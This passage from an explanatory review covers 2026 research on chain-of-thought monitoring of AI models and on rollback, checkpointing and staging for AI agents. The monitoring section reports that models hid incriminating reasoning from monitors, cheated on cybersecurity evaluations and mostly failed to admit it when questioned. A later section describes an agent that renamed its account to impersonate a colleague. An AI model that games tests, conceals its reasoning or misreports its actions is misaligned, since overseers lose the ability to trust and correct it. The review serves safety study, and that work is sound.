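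Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether a hint had influenced it, also helped monitors. They gained more when they could read the reasoning behind the model's replies than when they saw only the replies, which fits Young's finding about thinking text and answers. But each evaluation covers only one feature of a model's reasoning, and the results may not carry over to real misbehaviour.

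OpenAI's report does not cover branched reasoning. The benefit of longer reasoning might not apply if the monitor receives only the winning branch. Four branches of 1,000 tokens contain as much text as one chain of 4,000, but the monitor would receive only a quarter of it. A direct test could use the same runs and give monitors all the branches, only the winner, or a summary. Comparing the monitors' predictions would show how much leaving out branches affects them.

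Long reasoning can also leave out what an auditor needs most. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows that monitoring can fail on tasks where the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. For example, a model might have to write out a calculation to get its answer, but never mention what determined which figures it used.

### Can a weaker model follow the trace?

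Developers may use a weaker but more trusted model to read the records of a stronger one. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether weaker models could use a reasoning trace. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They showed two small models increasingly long portions of correct traces, starting with the first few steps, and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. Their main score is the small models' average accuracy across these portions.

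The paper's abstract says that the most accurate models ranked lowest. The results are more mixed:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9th |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4th |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7th |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and this score. The correlation based on the overall rankings of all 12 models is only about −0.17, which is too weak to establish a trend with so few models.

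A tidy trace was not always the most useful. Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote long, repetitive traces with a lot of backtracking, yet ranked in the top four. Gemma-3-12B backtracked least and ranked seventh. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not show that backtracking helps a reader, but it is a reason not to assume that an auditor would do better if the system removed failed attempts from the record.

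A model that can continue a trace may not be able to find a mistake in it. The score partly indicated how well weak models could check mathematical and logical traces, but it was less informative for traces that relied on facts.

### Newer models reveal less

OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used did not noticeably make reasoning harder to monitor, though this finding rested on two training runs. OpenAI's March 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave another reason for optimism about monitoring. A model that cannot easily control what it writes in its reasoning should be less able to leave out something a monitor needs.

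Both findings are less reassuring for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that it found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

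Shorter reasoning alone does not seem to explain Astra's lower monitorability. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card reports significantly lower monitorability for Astra than for Sol at most output lengths. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Redwood Research considers the cause of the lower monitorability unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting looped transformers and taking the technique further.

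In November 2026, OpenAI researchers published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The researchers used two indirect measures, how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write, and acknowledge that both are imperfect. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The control measure should be interpreted with caution. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that, across 12 models, the relationship between control and monitorability changed with the kind of control and the evaluation.

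AISI's own tests suggest the same. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Less written reasoning also makes some safety statistics harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure of how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to emphasize that the measure covers only what the model writes in its chain of thought. A lower count could therefore mean that the model thinks about grading or monitoring less often, or only that it writes those thoughts down less often.

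The reasoning may be missing at the step an auditor wants to understand. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models wrote hardly any reasoning about the step that AISI later flagged as cheating. In such cases, even a complete text log contains little more than the action itself. When AISI asked the models about the flagged step, they identified their behaviour and called it wrong less than half the time. OpenAI says that Astra's results show the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

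## Does undoing earlier moves help an agent finish its task?

Undoing earlier moves can help an agent finish its task if the software restores both the agent's context and its surroundings and keeps a note of what went wrong. Two systems from 2026 that work this way completed more tasks than agents that could not go back. But when models could undo moves in a set of grid puzzles without such a note, several of the stronger models solved fewer puzzles.

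If an agent deletes a file and then abandons its plan for another, the file is still missing. Undoing the move means restoring the files, running programs or web page to their earlier state, along with the agent's text.

### One rollback from start to finish

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that does this for files. In one test, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair part of Astropy, a software library for astronomy, and then catalog a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately damaged and had to stay exactly as they were. The agent repaired the library but ran the catalog program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six damaged files with valid ones. The rollback went as follows:

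1. **Detect trouble.** A checking program rejected the work, which met only the first eight of ten requirements.
2. **Choose a checkpoint.** The agent chose the point just before it ran the catalog program.
3. **Restore context and files together.** The software brought back the six damaged files and cut the conversation back to the same point. The library repairs came earlier, so they survived.
4. **Carry a note forward.** The agent had described what the wrong mode does to the files, and the software added this note to the restored context.
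5. **Continue.** The agent ran the program in the right mode and met all ten requirements.

An agent that could not go back made the same mistake. It later recreated the damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it ended at nine of ten. Another agent started over after every failure, with notes on its earlier attempts. Restarting brought back the original files but also discarded the finished repairs, and the agent ended at eight of ten after 26 restarts.

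AgentRewind records the state of the working folder at every model call and tool call. To restore a checkpoint, it deletes newer files, reverses edits and brings back deleted files. It takes earlier replies and tool results from a log, so it doesn't rerun any command. It doesn't restore running programs or anything outside the folder. Zhuang and colleagues mention other systems that cover some of this, including DeltaBox, which also restores running programs, and WebRollback, which returns a browser to an earlier page.

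### When only part of the state goes back

To find out what each part contributes, Zhuang and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used GPT-5.4 and MettleBench, their own set of 82 software engineering tasks:

| What the system restores or keeps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files, context and note | 87.8% |
| Files and note, but not context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |
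| Context and note, but not files | 43.9% |
| Nothing (no rollback) | 62.2% |

Restoring the agent's context but not the files was much worse than never going back. In the Astropy task, the agent would read a conversation in which it had not yet run the catalog program, although the program had already overwritten the six files.

Restoring only the files causes the opposite fault: the conversation describes a catalog that no longer exists. This version did about as well as no rollback. The mismatch may be easier to repair than the one left by restoring only the conversation, because an agent can find a missing file by checking the folder but can't recover an overwritten original that way.

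Rollback without a note also did worse than no rollback. The models ran at temperature zero, which makes them pick the most probable token, so without a note they would probably repeat the same mistake. The note might matter less if their choices were more random.

### How much AgentRewind helped

Each MettleBench task has 5 to 12 requirements, which the agent cannot see. After a rejected submission, it learns only about the first requirement that it failed. A run ends when the agent succeeds or fails the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

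| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start over with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a small model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind's lead is statistically significant in every comparison except against starting over with GPT-5.4 mini. The lead is modest on tasks that normally take few steps and larger on longer ones. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues continued each of 50 failed runs from identical copies of the failed state. Agents that could go back completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for agents that could not.

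MettleBench probably favours rollback. Many of its tasks involve operations that the tools cannot reverse, such as rewriting a project's history, and the researchers accepted a task only if doing the steps in the wrong order made it fail. Every task can still be solved without rollback. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, the gain from rollback was much smaller. AgentRewind completed 83.1% of the tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting over, a lead of four tasks over continuing.

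Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on time, steps or tokens, and report neither token use nor money spent, so it is unclear how much extra time, computation and money AgentRewind needs. It continued to improve after the other strategies had levelled off, so some of its extra successes took longer runs. More attempts alone don't explain its lead, because the agents that started over could also try many times.

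### Restoring the state and keeping the lesson

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, present a system called Rollback-Induced Reflection, or RIR. In RIR, the agent can ask to go back, but another call to the same model reviews the request and may refuse it. The reviewer also checks the run on a schedule, in case the agent has not noticed that it is stuck. After each check, it rates the urgency of the next one from 0 to 1:

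steps until the next review = 4 + 4 × (1 − urgency)

An urgency of 0.75, for example, leads to a review after five steps.

RIR's notes contain the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and the reasons for the latest failure. They leave out the agent's current situation, because a statement such as "I am holding the soap" may be false after a rollback.

Yu and colleagues tested RIR on household chores in a text world (ALFWorld), simple science experiments in another text world (ScienceWorld), and questions that require web searches, files and code (GAIA). The table shows average success rates across the three:

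| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct: no recovery | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| Reflexion: one fresh start with a written lesson | 43.9% | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| GA-Rollback: regular checks and rollbacks | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
| RIR | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

RIR also beat Self-Refine and LATS, a tree-search method, on average with all three models. GA-Rollback did worse than no recovery in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. It rolled back about three times per task on ScienceWorld, compared with about once for RIR, so it may have discarded more sound work. When Yu and colleagues combined GA-Rollback with Reflexion, the average rose to 61.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 74.8% for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen3.8-27B average was within two points of RIR's.

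They also separated rollback from the lesson, using 271 ScienceWorld tasks:

| Version | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 31.37% | 67.89% | 70.11% |
| Lesson only | 33.95% | 70.48% | 75.64% |
| Rollback only | 35.42% | 69.37% | 74.17% |
| Both | 36.67% | 76.75% | 79.70% |

Either part alone added 1.5 to 5.5 points, and both together added 5.3 to 9.6. The combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains only with DeepSeek-V3. The differences for Qwen3-14B are small enough to be due to chance. The paper says its results are averages of three runs but doesn't report how much the runs varied. All but one of the 12 rates in this table correspond to a whole number of tasks, which is what single runs would produce.

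With DeepSeek-V3, RIR averaged 42.4 steps per ScienceWorld task, plus about ten extra model calls to review the run, choose checkpoints and write notes. The version with only the lesson averaged 36.5 steps and about eight extra calls. These counts may understate the added computation, because a reviewer has to read the run so far.

### Choosing the checkpoint

AgentRewind lets the agent choose from a list of up to 80 checkpoints, each with a summary of what happened next. RIR makes the choice in two stages. It first picks out the part of the run that probably contains the cause, from checkpoint l to checkpoint u, and then aims for:

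the latest checkpoint between l and u at which the cause of the failure is absent

The choice of where to roll back to matters. On ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B scored 71.96% with a checkpoint chosen in one stage and 71.59% when it always returned to the start. Both scores are below the 75.64% it achieved with the lesson and no rollback.

Yu and colleagues prove that the best possible recovery policy cannot do worse when it has more checkpoints to choose from, since it can ignore the extra ones. A real model may choose badly, as in one of their failed runs. The agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop and could hold only one object at a time, but it began by picking up a hand towel:

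| Checkpoint | Action that followed | In the agent's hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Go to the towel holder | Nothing |
| 1 | Take the towel | Nothing |
| 2 | Go to the sink | Towel |
| 3 | Try to clean the towel | Towel |

When the agent later tried to pick up the cloth, the environment returned only "Nothing happens." The right choice was checkpoint 1, the last one where the agent's hand was empty. But the reviewer blamed the sink and the objects, and six of the nine rollbacks went to checkpoint 2, where the agent was already holding the towel. The fourth rollback went to checkpoint 0, but by then the notes wrongly listed the cloth as impossible to pick up. The agent took the towel again and eventually ran out of steps.

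If checkpoint 2 had been the earliest one saved, every rollback would have left the towel in the agent's hand. The agent would then have had to put the towel down as a new step, or restart the task if the software could recreate the beginning. Neither paper tests this, because both systems save checkpoints from the first step. Even with those early checkpoints, a mistake in the instructions or the original files would remain after every rollback.

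A limit on the number of checkpoints could also stop an agent from rolling back far enough to undo the cause of a failure. Without rollback, three of the seven models that Zhuang and colleagues tested averaged more than 300 model and tool calls per task. If about half of those were model calls, an average run would have about 150 possible checkpoints, and a list of the latest 80 would leave out about the first half of the run. The researchers tested AgentRewind only with the two GPT-5.4 models, whose runs were much shorter.

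### Why permission to undo lowered some scores

Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, tested eight models on 500 grid puzzles in an environment called Spatial-Gym. The model had to draw a line from a start to an end, one move at a time, while following rules such as separating squares of different colours. In one version, it could retrace its line.

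Letting models undo moves raised the scores of some weaker models by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points and lowered those of some stronger ones by 1.8 to 5.8. GPT-OSS-120B's score dropped the most, from 16.0% to 10.2%, even though it reached the end of more puzzles (94%, up from 85%). No gain exceeded 14 puzzles out of 500, so some of the gains may be due to chance.

Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that training rewards confident answers and discourages models from correcting themselves. The stronger models did backtrack less. GPT-OSS-120B typically took about 1.2 steps for every step in its final path, compared with 2.2 for Magistral Small, a weaker model. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-R1-Zero revise its written reasoning more often. A strong model may also compare routes in its reasoning before it moves, and so have less to undo. Backtracking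 rarely also doesn't explain why having the option would lower a score by almost six points.

Another of their explanations is based on line length. Models drew shorter lines when they could undo moves, but the rules often require a detour. A program that always takes the shortest route solves 6.4% of the puzzles, so a drift towards shorter lines would help models that score below that level and hurt those above it. This fits the direction of the results, but nobody has tested it by controlling line length.

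The way Spatial-Gym offers undo probably affects the results too. A model learns whether it has broken a rule only when its line reaches the end, and by then the puzzle is over. Before that, the only obvious sign of trouble is a dead end. This would explain why undo helped models finish puzzles without making their solutions more accurate.

The model also has to go back one move at a time, and the grid keeps no record of the route it abandoned. In an example from the version without undo, GPT-OSS-120B had to guess where the line had started on only its second move, which suggests it could not read its earlier reasoning. If it also cannot do so with undo, Spatial-Gym resembles AgentRewind without its note, which also performed worse than the agent did without rollback.

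Strong models can benefit from going back under other conditions. AgentRewind improved GPT-5.4 by 25.6 points and the weaker GPT-5.4 mini by 17.5. But those models worked on different tasks, so we cannot separate the effects of training, task and the form of undo from this comparison. A direct test would give GPT-OSS-120B the same puzzles with early warnings about broken rules, notes on abandoned routes, both or neither.

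## What if an abandoned branch has already acted on the world?

Restoring the model's context doesn't reverse a payment or recall an email that an abandoned branch has sent. A system can avoid much of this problem by delaying such actions until it has chosen a branch. Once it has taken such an action, it can only try to compensate for it, often with someone else's help.

### Three kinds of rollback

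Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, distinguish three operations that go by the name of rollback:

- Internal-state rollback reverts something the agent has stored, such as a fact in its memory.
- Workflow rollback compensates for the finished steps of a task that stopped halfway, for example by cancelling a flight when the hotel turns out to be full.
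- External-effect rollback undoes a change that has already happened outside the system, such as a payment.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's earlier context would give it another chance to find Alex, but the account would still have the wrong name. The agent could rename the account again, but it could not take back the message once the colleague had read it.

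Other effects vary in the same way:

| Effect | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| An edited file in the agent's own folder | Restore a saved copy | Nothing, if nobody else has used the file |
| A hotel booking | Cancel it | A cancellation fee |
| A payment | Ask for a refund | The loss, if the payee refuses |
| A file deleted from an outside service | Ask the service to restore it | The loss, if the service kept no copy |
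| An email | Send a correction | The recipient's knowledge of the first email |
| A published password | Change the password | Anything somebody did with it in the meantime |

Ding and colleagues list payments, deletions and external messages as irreversible. A payment is irreversible only in that the agent's software cannot take it back on its own, since the payee can still return the money, whereas nothing can undo an email that somebody has read.

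### Paying the same invoice twice

Rollback can also cause new effects. Suppose an agent has to pay a $500 invoice, and every payment request carries a reference number:

1. The software saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent writes the reference 7F3A and asks the bank to pay $500.
3. The bank pays and stores the reference.
4. The agent crashes before it can record the payment.
5. The software restores the checkpoint, so the context contains no sign of the payment.
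6. The agent writes a new reference, C219, and asks the bank to pay $500.
7. The bank has no record of C219, so it pays again.

The supplier now has $1,000, and the bank's records show two ordinary payments.

Many services guard against duplicates with an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. The service stores the key with its reply. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored reply and does nothing else. If the agent had used 7F3A both times, it would have received the receipt for the first payment, and no more money would have moved.

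This works only if the key stays the same. An ordinary program can repeat its original request after a restart, but a language model writes the request again from scratch. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that the text can change even at temperature zero, because small rounding differences in the hardware can lead to different tokens. If the agent gets its key from a random generator, the second key will differ anyway.

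Computing the key from the text of the request doesn't solve the problem either. As Wang and colleagues note, a retry may differ in content and form, so its key may not match the original's. For example, "Invoice 1042" and "Inv. 1042" would produce different keys for the same payment.

Before sending the request, the surrounding software should therefore create one key for each intended payment and save it where a restore does not affect it. In the example, the key could be "payment of invoice 1042". The amount and the payee would not be enough, because the company might owe the same supplier $500 twice.

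Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint could make it repeat a payment. They used Claude Code, a program that runs coding agents, with the model Qwen3-32B. They connected the agent to a simulated bank that detected duplicates by reference number, and placed the checkpoint just before the transfer. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did.

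They conclude that agents "inevitably" produce different calls after a restore, but ten trials of one setup can't establish that. If duplicates occurred 75% of the time, about 6% of such experiments would still produce them in all ten trials. The results do show that a bank's duplicate detection can fail in this way, and nothing about the cause is specific to Qwen3-32B.

### What agent frameworks guarantee

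Developers usually build agents with a framework, which handles tool calls, checkpoints and restarts. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 of them, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Google ADK, OpenAI Agents and Claude Code. None enforced exactly-once effects, which would ensure that an intended action happens only once even if the agent repeats the tool call.

The survey lists at least 45 problems, drawn largely from bug reports and user forums. CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and users of n8n, a tool for automating business tasks, reported repeated charges. In Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of others. These reports show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often. In some of them, a tool ran twice after a user approved a call, with no rollback involved.

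When Zheng and colleagues consulted the Google ADK documentation on 20 March 2026, it contained an explicit warning that rewinding a session cannot undo external side effects. Google may have changed the rewind feature or the documentation since then.

Ding and colleagues reviewed the public documentation for the memory features of ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude Code. Users of such products can generally inspect, edit or delete what the assistant has stored, but the documented controls rarely let them reverse an external action that a stored memory influenced.

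### Why audit and rollback fail together

Few studies of persistent agents address rollback. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 88 with auditing its use and only 27 with any form of rollback. None reports how often recovery succeeded after stored information went wrong, or what resources it required.

The 27 works cover all three kinds of rollback, so fewer than 27 may be able to reverse an external effect. Ding and colleagues call their counts estimates rather than a census, but they searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects in most of their later rounds, so the low number is unlikely to be due to a lack of searching.

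They argue that audit and rollback both fail if a system has not recorded provenance, meaning where information came from and how the system used it. Suppose an agent stores the wrong bank details for a supplier and makes 200 payments over the next month, six of them with those details. If each payment record links to the stored information it used, an auditor can find the six payments and the company can try to recover them. Without those links, the auditor cannot explain the payments and the company cannot tell which ones to reverse.

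The reasoning log can link each action to the stored facts the agent used, if the system records those links when it acts. Adding them later would mean guessing which facts the agent had used.

Current tests offer little evidence about recovery from external effects. Ding and colleagues note that AppWorld and τ-bench, two sets of tasks for agents that use tools, measure whether an action was correct but not whether the system could trace and undo a wrong one. Wang and colleagues used a language model to examine 95 failed runs from other collections, and it classified 35 as recoverable by restoring only the agent's own state. But none of those runs had changed a third-party system, so the figure does not apply to payments or messages.

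### Holding effects back until a branch wins

The safest way to deal with an abandoned branch's effects is to keep them from happening until the system has chosen a branch. This is called staging. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, present a system that stages the effects of a whole task:

1. **Intercept the calls.** Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and assigns every call to the current task.
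2. **Change a copy.** The agent edits and deletes files in a separate copy of its workspace. It can read its own changes, but the real files stay as they were.
3. **Queue outside actions.** Emails, payments and similar requests go into an outbox. Each entry includes the destination, the content, an idempotency key and a record of the information it came from.
4. **Validate everything together.** Cordon checks the file changes and the queued actions against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the system's rules.
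5. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the approved actions. If not, it discards the copy and cancels the queue.

Checking the whole task can catch problems that are invisible in any single call. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that contain a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a message to the team. Reading logs and messaging colleagues are both routine, but the message could reveal the key. Cordon can stop the message because the outbox entry links it to the summary, and the summary to the logs.

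The same design could give each branch its own outbox. Suppose an agent considers paying an invoice by card in one branch and by bank transfer in another. If the system chose the bank transfer, it would release that request and delete the card request without ever sending it. Chen and colleagues built Cordon for whole tasks and did not test it on rival branches.

Staging doesn't work when a later step needs a real reply. For example, an agent may need a hotel's confirmation number before it can arrange a visitor's pass, and it can't get that number without sending the booking. The agent must then either pause the branch until the system chooses it, or send the booking and risk having to cancel it.

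### How well Cordon worked

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows of their own, each of which led the agent towards a harmful effect, such as deleting a large number of files or sending out information derived from a secret. The harmful effect happened in all 45 workflows when there was no protection, and Cordon prevented it every time.

For comparison, the researchers wrote simplified versions of nine kinds of existing defence, such as restrictions on commands and filters on outgoing text. These stopped 14 of the harmful effects, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. The comparison puts the existing defences at a disadvantage because the researchers tested each workflow with only one of them, while a real system might use several at once. The researchers also designed both the workflows and the rules that Cordon enforced.

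A system that blocked everything would also stop 45 out of 45, so Cordon must also let ordinary work through. On part of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent completed 87.5% of tasks without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On part of Terminal-Bench, it completed every task with or without Cordon. Chen and colleagues treat the τ-bench difference as normal variation. If that part had 40 tasks, for example, the difference would be a single task.

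The effect on running time depended on what happened to risky actions:

| Setting | Average time per workflow | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 seconds | |
| Approve risky actions | 31.35 seconds | +22.7% |
| Approve some and reject others | 31.12 seconds | +21.8% |
| Reject risky actions | 23.64 seconds | −7.5% |

These times include waiting for approval. Excluding that wait, workflows took 24.6–27.9% less time with Cordon, largely because it cut some harmful runs short. Ordinary tasks would not save time that way, and the paper gives no running times for them. Cordon's own work took 22–23% of the time, excluding approval waits. If it took the same share of a task that ran to the end, the task would take about 30% longer than without Cordon.

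The researchers tested rollback separately on five prepared failures, with three trials of each, and compared Cordon with Git, a standard program for tracking versions of files:

| Method | Time for the rollback | Time including the failed step and a check | Trials that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 0 of 15 |
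| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git methods left behind files that Git was not tracking. Adding a cleanup step removed most of these files but did not restore changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback was the fastest, but its whole procedure took longer because it does more preparation before a failure. All of these times are tiny compared with the 25 seconds an average workflow took.

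### A log that rollback cannot erase

A restore can erase a payment from the agent's context, so the log of external actions has to stay outside the part that goes back. Cordon keeps such a log and uses it to decide what to do after a crash:

| Situation at the time of the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| It had prepared the task but not run anything | Aborts |
| It had run some of the commands | Leaves the task for a person to review |
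| It was validating the task | Validates it again |
| It had approved the changes but not finished saving them | Finishes if the files still match its record, and otherwise rolls back |
| It had already sent an external request | Does not send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed |

Zheng and colleagues propose logging the calls made by agents that retry after a restore. A second language model would compare each new call with those in the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times. If the new call meant the same as an earlier one, the software would return the earlier reply without repeating the action. If the payee or another important detail had changed, the software would block the call until the agent or a person explicitly started a new branch.

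In the invoice example, this would stop the second payment even though the agent had written a new reference. But the researchers did not build or test the system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. It might mistake a genuine second order for a repeat, or a repeat for a new order.

### One safe merge and one unsafe one

A log can also show which branches are still compatible with what has already happened. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out exact conditions for this compatibility. In its main example, an agent buys one laptop for a school. The school must approve the purchase once, the agent must pay exactly one supplier, and the supplier may ship only after payment. The agent explores supplier L in one branch and supplier R in the other.

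A merge that selects L is safe if nothing has happened yet in R's branch and the school has signed its agreement to drop R. The log then contains the approval but no payment, so the agent can pay L and have the laptop shipped. The signature matters because the task required both options to stay open, and without it the agent could narrow the school's choice just by asking for a merge.

The merge is unsafe if the agent has already authorized payment to R. Suppose the agent then restores a checkpoint from before the approval, explores L and asks to continue with that branch. L looks like a valid choice because the restored context contains neither the approval nor the payment. The log still contains both, so the system refuses the merge because continuing with L could pay two suppliers. The system also would not ask the school for approval again, because the log links the restored request to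 the school's earlier approval.

To reach these verdicts, a checking program works as follows:

1. It uses the log to work out which outcomes the task still requires.
2. It lists every permitted order of actions that leads to one of those outcomes.
3. It removes an order if following it could leave another required outcome possible but with no permitted way to finish.
4. It repeats the third step until there is nothing more to remove.

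The system may allow any remaining order, but no others. If no orders remain, the operation is unsafe, and the list of removals proves it.

The checker can reject a combination of two plans that are each safe alone. Suppose a normal software release requires approval before the software goes live, while an emergency release goes live first and requires a report afterwards. A combined plan has to keep both options open, but if the software goes live first, it is too late to approve the normal release, and if the system prevents that, the emergency release becomes impossible.

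Zheng and colleagues prove that the checker accepts an operation exactly when there is a safe way to carry it out. They also prove that any exact checker needs four kinds of information:

- the structure of the task and the outcomes it requires
- which calls refer to the same action
- what the system has already authorized and how far each branch has got
- which rules apply to a call made while the operation is under way

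If a checker lacks any one of them, it may be unable to distinguish two situations that need opposite answers. The second item is another form of the problem in the invoice example, because the text of two payment requests does not show whether they are the same payment.

The researchers checked a core part of the theory with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and proved the more general results by hand. The checker passed all 19 tests written for the paper. It took 0.11 to 53.47 milliseconds to accept an operation in tasks with 2 to 128 possible outcomes. It could become much slower when many actions can happen in any order, since six such actions have 720 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million.

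The guarantee also rests on the strong assumptions that every tool call goes through the trusted software and that someone has correctly described the task, its rules and its calls in advance. The tests cover the checker, not agents that deal with real banks or suppliers.

### After the request has gone out

The log in the laptop example records what the system authorized, which is not always what the supplier or the bank did. If the connection fails after the agent sends a payment request, the log contains the request but not the outcome. The agent can safely resend the request if the bank accepts idempotency keys, or check the outcome if the bank lets customers look up a payment. If the bank offers neither, the agent risks either leaving the invoice unpaid or paying it twice. Cordon doesn't resend such requests automatically, and Zheng and colleagues assume that the outside service offers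 one of those two protections.

When the system knows that an unwanted effect has happened, it can try a compensating action. Database researchers described this method in 1987 under the name "saga", and Chen and colleagues build on their work. For a business trip, it could work like this:

1. Before starting, the system pairs each booking with a way to cancel it.
2. It books the flight and then the hotel, and logs each one.
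3. The visitor's pass turns out to be unavailable, so the trip cannot go ahead.
4. The system cancels the hotel and then the flight, in the reverse of the order in which it booked them.

Each cancellation or refund request needs its own idempotency key, or a retry after a crash could cause a second refund. Compensation also doesn't fully restore the original situation. The airline may charge a fee, and if the agent wants the flight back an hour later, someone else may have the seat.

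Whether the action can be undone therefore depends on the service that accepted the request. A hotel may have a deadline for cancellations, and a bank may be unable to recall a transfer. In the invoice example, the company can use a good log to prove that the second $500 was a mistake, but it still needs the bank or the supplier to return the money.
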